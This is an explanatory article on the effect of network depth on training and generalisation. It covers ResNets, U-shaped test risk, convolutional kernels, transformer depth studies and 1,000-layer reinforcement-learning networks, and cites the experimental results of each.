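In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) added up to eight extra copies of the last convolutional layer to an image classifier, leaving the other layers unchanged. The error levelled off and then rose.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues traced this kind of failure to higher training error. They trained "plain" convolutional networks, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Their layer counts include the output layer, so a 20-layer network has 19 hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, and a higher test error as a result. With 110 layers, the error stayed above 60%. On ImageNet, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training.

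Kaiming He and colleagues call this the degradation problem. A lack of representational power can't be the cause, because the 34-layer network could copy the 18-layer network's weights and use its other 16 layers to pass values on unchanged. A ReLU layer does this when its weight matrix is the identity, since the values it receives from an earlier ReLU are never negative. So the deeper network has a solution at least as good as the shallower one's, but training doesn't find it.

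Vanishing gradients, the usual explanation, don't seem to be why more layers stopped helping. The slope of the loss with respect to an early weight is a product of factors from all the later layers, so it can shrink towards zero in a deep network. But He and colleagues used batch normalisation and checked that the slopes kept a healthy size. They also trained for three times as many steps, which didn't help. They suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason open.

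### Residual connections

Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

y = W₂·ReLU(W₁x) + x

If the best thing a block can do is nothing, its weights only have to shrink to zero, and weight decay already pushes them that way. A plain block would have to learn the identity matrix instead. The addition needs no extra parameters, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks of exactly the same size. These are their error rates on ImageNet's validation images:

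| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

At 18 layers, the residual connections only made training faster. Going from 18 to 34 layers slightly reduced accuracy without these connections but raised it by nearly three points with them. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers, built from a slightly different block, had error rates of 22.9%, 21.8% and 21.4%.

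The 34-layer residual network also had a much lower training error than the 18-layer one, so its advantage on new images comes at least partly from fitting the training data better. That advantage doesn't show that a deeper network generalises better than a shallower one that fits the training data equally well.

Residual connections don't always eliminate the problem. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) trained simplified networks and compared their training losses after a fixed number of epochs. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network needed a learning rate one-tenth that of the others to train at all, so slower training may explain part of its higher loss.

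### Networks that fit but generalise worse

He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, and its training error fell below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, whereas a 110-layer network with a similar training error averaged 6.61% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. They blamed overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 images and they used no dropout.

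Parameter count alone probably doesn't explain why extra layers stop helping, because two-layer networks keep improving even after they are wide enough to fit their training data. *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network* (2013) used the same weights in every layer, so extra layers added no parameters. Accuracy generally improved with depth on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, but at eight layers the test error on CIFAR-10 rose while the training error was still falling.

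*On the Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2015) also reports that test error falls and then rises as layers are added, in networks with a limited number of hidden units. It explains this with an upper bound on the test error. One term in the bound counts the training examples that the network classifies by only a small margin, and this term shrinks with depth. Another term measures the network's capacity and grows with depth. Their sum can therefore fall and then rise, but the test error itself need not follow the bound.

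Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) ran the most direct test of when more layers stop helping, in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*. They trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with data augmentation and a squared loss. At each of three widths, every network fitted the training data almost perfectly. Test loss fell as they added layers, then rose beyond a critical depth. Networks narrower than these could not reach zero training loss even at large depths, and their test loss levelled off without clearly rising. When the researchers cut the training set to 5,000 images, test loss increased with depth.

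Extra layers don't have to make a network generalise worse. *Learning Ability of Interpolating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proves that if a convolutional network predicts well but doesn't fit all its training data exactly, adding certain layers can make it fit every training example while keeping the same error bound. The proof constructs these layers directly, so it leaves open whether training would produce them.

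### Why a convolutional kernel has a best depth

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler found the same pattern in convolutional kernels, which fit their training data exactly at every depth. Arora and colleagues also found that their convolutional kernels did slightly worse with 20 hidden layers than with ten. Networks without nonlinear units are simple enough to show how this can happen.

Take images that are a single row of p pixels, and filters three pixels wide. The kernel of a very wide linear network with D convolutional layers compares two images by adding up products of their pixels:

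K(x, x′) = sum over i and j of Θ_D(i, j)·xᵢ·x′ⱼ

Each added layer changes the weights Θ, apart from their overall scale, by the rule

Θ_D(i, j) = Θ_(D−1)(i − 1, j − 1) + Θ_(D−1)(i, j) + Θ_(D−1)(i + 1, j + 1)

where terms outside the image count as zero. If the network averages over positions before its output, all the weights start equal. The kernel then compares only the total brightness of the two images, which is a poor way to recognise anything.

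As layers are added, pairs of distant pixels lose influence, because one of the two soon reaches the edge, where terms are missing from the sum. In a row of p pixels, the weight of pairs m pixels apart grows in the long run by a factor of 1 + 2cos(π/(p − m + 1)) per layer. For a row of 28 pixels, the factor is 2.99 for pixels in the same position, 2.96 for pixels 14 apart and 1 for pixels at opposite ends. Relative to pixels in the same position, pairs at opposite ends therefore lose two thirds of their weight with every layer, and pairs 14 apart lose about 1%. With infinitely many layers, the kernel matches pixels one by one and ignores their neighbours. The best kernel has an intermediate number of layers, so that it combines pixels over about the right distance.

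On images of the digits 0 and 1, this kernel's test loss fell and then rose as depth increased, and was lowest near the depth at which Θ best matched the correct rule. But the mechanism depends on how the network treats the edges of the image. If the filters wrap around from one edge to the other, depth doesn't change the kernel. The mechanism is therefore one way a best depth can arise, but it may not be why trained ResNets have one.

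### From ResNet-20 to ResNet-110

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler concluded that convolutional networks that interpolate get worse beyond some depth. Li and Xu (2026) later tested a similar range of depths and did not reach such a point. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, they trained six of He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 designs on the full training set. The training error was 0.16% with 20 layers and rounded to zero with 56 or more. The last column adds Li and Xu's training error to their generalisation gap.

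| Layers | Parameters | Test error, He and colleagues | Test error, Li and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% | 7.68% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% | 6.98% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% | 6.28% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% | 6.37% |
| 74 | 1.14 million | | 6.15% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.61% | 5.76% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% | |

In Li and Xu's runs, the generalisation gap falls from 7.5 points to 5.8 as depth increases. The slight rise between 44 and 56 layers amounts to ten test images and could easily be chance. The overall fall is about five times its standard error, so it is probably real. But the 110-layer network also has 6.4 times as many parameters as the 20-layer one, so the sweep doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size. The training recipe matters about as much as depth or size. Li and Xu's 44-layer network has a lower test error than He and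 colleagues' 110-layer one.

The two studies differ in loss, number of training images and network design, and any of these differences could move the turning point. The amount of data is a plausible reason, because Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler used half as many images, and Peleg and Hein's networks, trained on a few dozen images at most, gained nothing from depth.

Li and Xu explain the improvement by a measure they call Riemannian dimension, which roughly counts the directions that each layer's outputs use across the training set. Their theorem limits the generalisation gap to a constant times

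√(Riemannian dimension / n)

plus smaller terms. From 20 to 110 layers, the measure falls from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, which they interpret as deeper networks compressing their features more strongly.

There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. Even for the 110-layer network, the formula gives a limit of about 7 on a gap that can't exceed 1. Between 20 and 32 layers, the measure rises while the gap falls. When Li and Xu widened fully connected networks on MNIST, the measure fell by a quarter while the gap showed no clear trend. They also report that the effective rank of the input layer drops from 384 to zero as depth grows. Every network receives the same images, so this drop can't reflect compression by the network. It must come from how the measure scales each layer's outputs by the size of the later weights and ignores directions below a tolerance chosen separately for each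 network. The figure of 384 is also the highest value their approximation can give, so the true value could be higher.

### Trading depth for width

If depth helps only up to a point, a wider network with fewer layers might do as well. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) showed in *Wide Residual Networks* that a widened residual network with 16 layers was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than earlier residual networks with a thousand. In *Non-deep Networks*, Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues (2021) introduced ParNet, which has 12 layers arranged in parallel branches. It classified more than 80% of ImageNet's held-out images correctly, slightly more than He and colleagues' 152-layer network, though training methods had improved in the six years between them. These results show that a dozen or so layers can be enough for tasks on which people once used over a hundred, but they don't show that one hidden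 layer would be enough.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues varied the depth of transformers at fixed sizes of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Each transformer layer contains an attention step, which moves information between words, and a small network with one hidden layer. The researchers narrowed that hidden layer as they added layers, to keep the total number of parameters fixed. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, on held-out text.

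| Model size | Best number of layers | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times |

Most of the gain came from the first few layers. Going from one layer to two made a large difference, and going from two to four made a much smaller one. Beyond the best depth, perplexity rose again, roughly from the point where the hidden layer became narrower than the model's representation of a word. If each word is represented by d numbers, the attention step has 4d² parameters and a hidden layer of h units has 2dh. With the usual h = 4d, each layer has 12d² parameters in total. Doubling the number of layers without adding parameters leaves 6d² for each, of which attention takes 4d², so h falls to d. Tripling the number would leave nothing for the hidden layer. The harm from too many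 layers in this experiment is therefore also harm from hidden layers that are too narrow.

Petty and colleagues then tested a more demanding form of generalisation, in which the test examples combine familiar pieces in new ways. For instance, a model might have to interpret "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as a subject. Deeper models did better even when the models being compared started with equal perplexity, so better language modelling alone didn't explain the benefit. On three of the four tasks, the benefit stopped growing after two to six layers. On the hedgehog task, even the deepest models failed when the sentence structure was new, such as when clauses were nested more deeply than in training.

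Larger models show a similar limit. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with between 17 million and 7 billion parameters. They estimate that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore have about 1.3 times as many layers and be 2.2 times as wide. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion, or about 13% higher perplexity. This difference doesn't show whether the deeper model was harder to train or generalised worse.

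The distinction between fitting the training data and generalising matters less for language models than for image classifiers. When a model passes over its training text only once, each passage is new when its loss is measured, so the training loss is close to the loss on held-out text. Such a model doesn't interpolate its training data, and depth mainly affects how well it can fit language.

### What the later layers of language models do

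Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, estimated the separate effects of depth and width from about 200 published training results. They fitted the formula

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training text and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent for depth was 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. Doubling the number of layers about halves it. This describes how loss depends on depth and doesn't separate fitting from generalisation.

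Averaging would produce this law if many layers each estimated the same correction with independent errors, because the squared error of their average falls as 1/ℓ. Measurements inside trained models are consistent with this. In the middle layers, the average change that a layer makes to a word's representation shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, and successive changes point in largely unrelated directions. If each layer instead built more abstract features from those of the layer before, deeper models should share the shallower models' early steps and add new ones. Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The loss again fell as 1/ℓ when the teacher's layers had unrelated weights. When the teacher's layers all had the same weights, so that its computation followed a smooth path, the exponent rose from about 1 to about 3 with enough training.

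Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, as it processed school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's prediction for the current word but had little effect on what later layers computed or on predictions for future words. Those layers seem to refine a prediction that already exists. The models didn't rely more on later layers for harder problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. The researchers also predicted the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

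These experiments examine the computation inside trained models and don't measure generalisation. To assess generalisation, Csordás and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 132 open models. Deeper models scored higher, even after allowing for width. The models also differ in training data and age, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only depth.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same underuse of layers in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. However, one Qwen model that Csordás and colleagues examined uses all its layers. Transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic also used later layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this. These transformers solved 41% of held-out problems longer than those in training when they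 learned to predict both the questions and the answers, and 48% when they learned to predict only the answers. A design that applies the same layers repeatedly solved 36% and 63%, respectively.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results. Networks for controlling simulated robots usually have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used residual connections and normalisation to extend them to as many as 1,024. They trained one part of the system to recognise which future states follow from an action, and another to choose actions that lead to a given goal. They scored the system by how much time the robot spent near its goal.

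Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 raised scores two- to fivefold on tasks with a robot arm and more than fiftyfold on some tasks with a humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers but walked with 16. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared depth with width, 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of 2,048, which have more than twenty times as many parameters.

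Most of these scores are for tasks that the robot practised during training, so they measure how well it learned those tasks more than how well it generalises to new ones. One experiment used unseen tasks: a four-legged robot trained in a maze on journeys of at most 3 units, then was tested on longer ones of up to about 6. With a 4-layer network it completed only the easiest journeys, with 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes completed the hardest.

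Deeper networks also gather better data, because a more capable robot explores more of its surroundings. To separate this effect from learning, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data collected by a third. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one if the third network was deep, but both did badly if it was shallow and explored little. The gains also depend on the training method. With several standard alternatives, performance stopped improving at 4 layers. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from depth when networks learned from a fixed collection of recorded experience, and 4-layer networks often did best.
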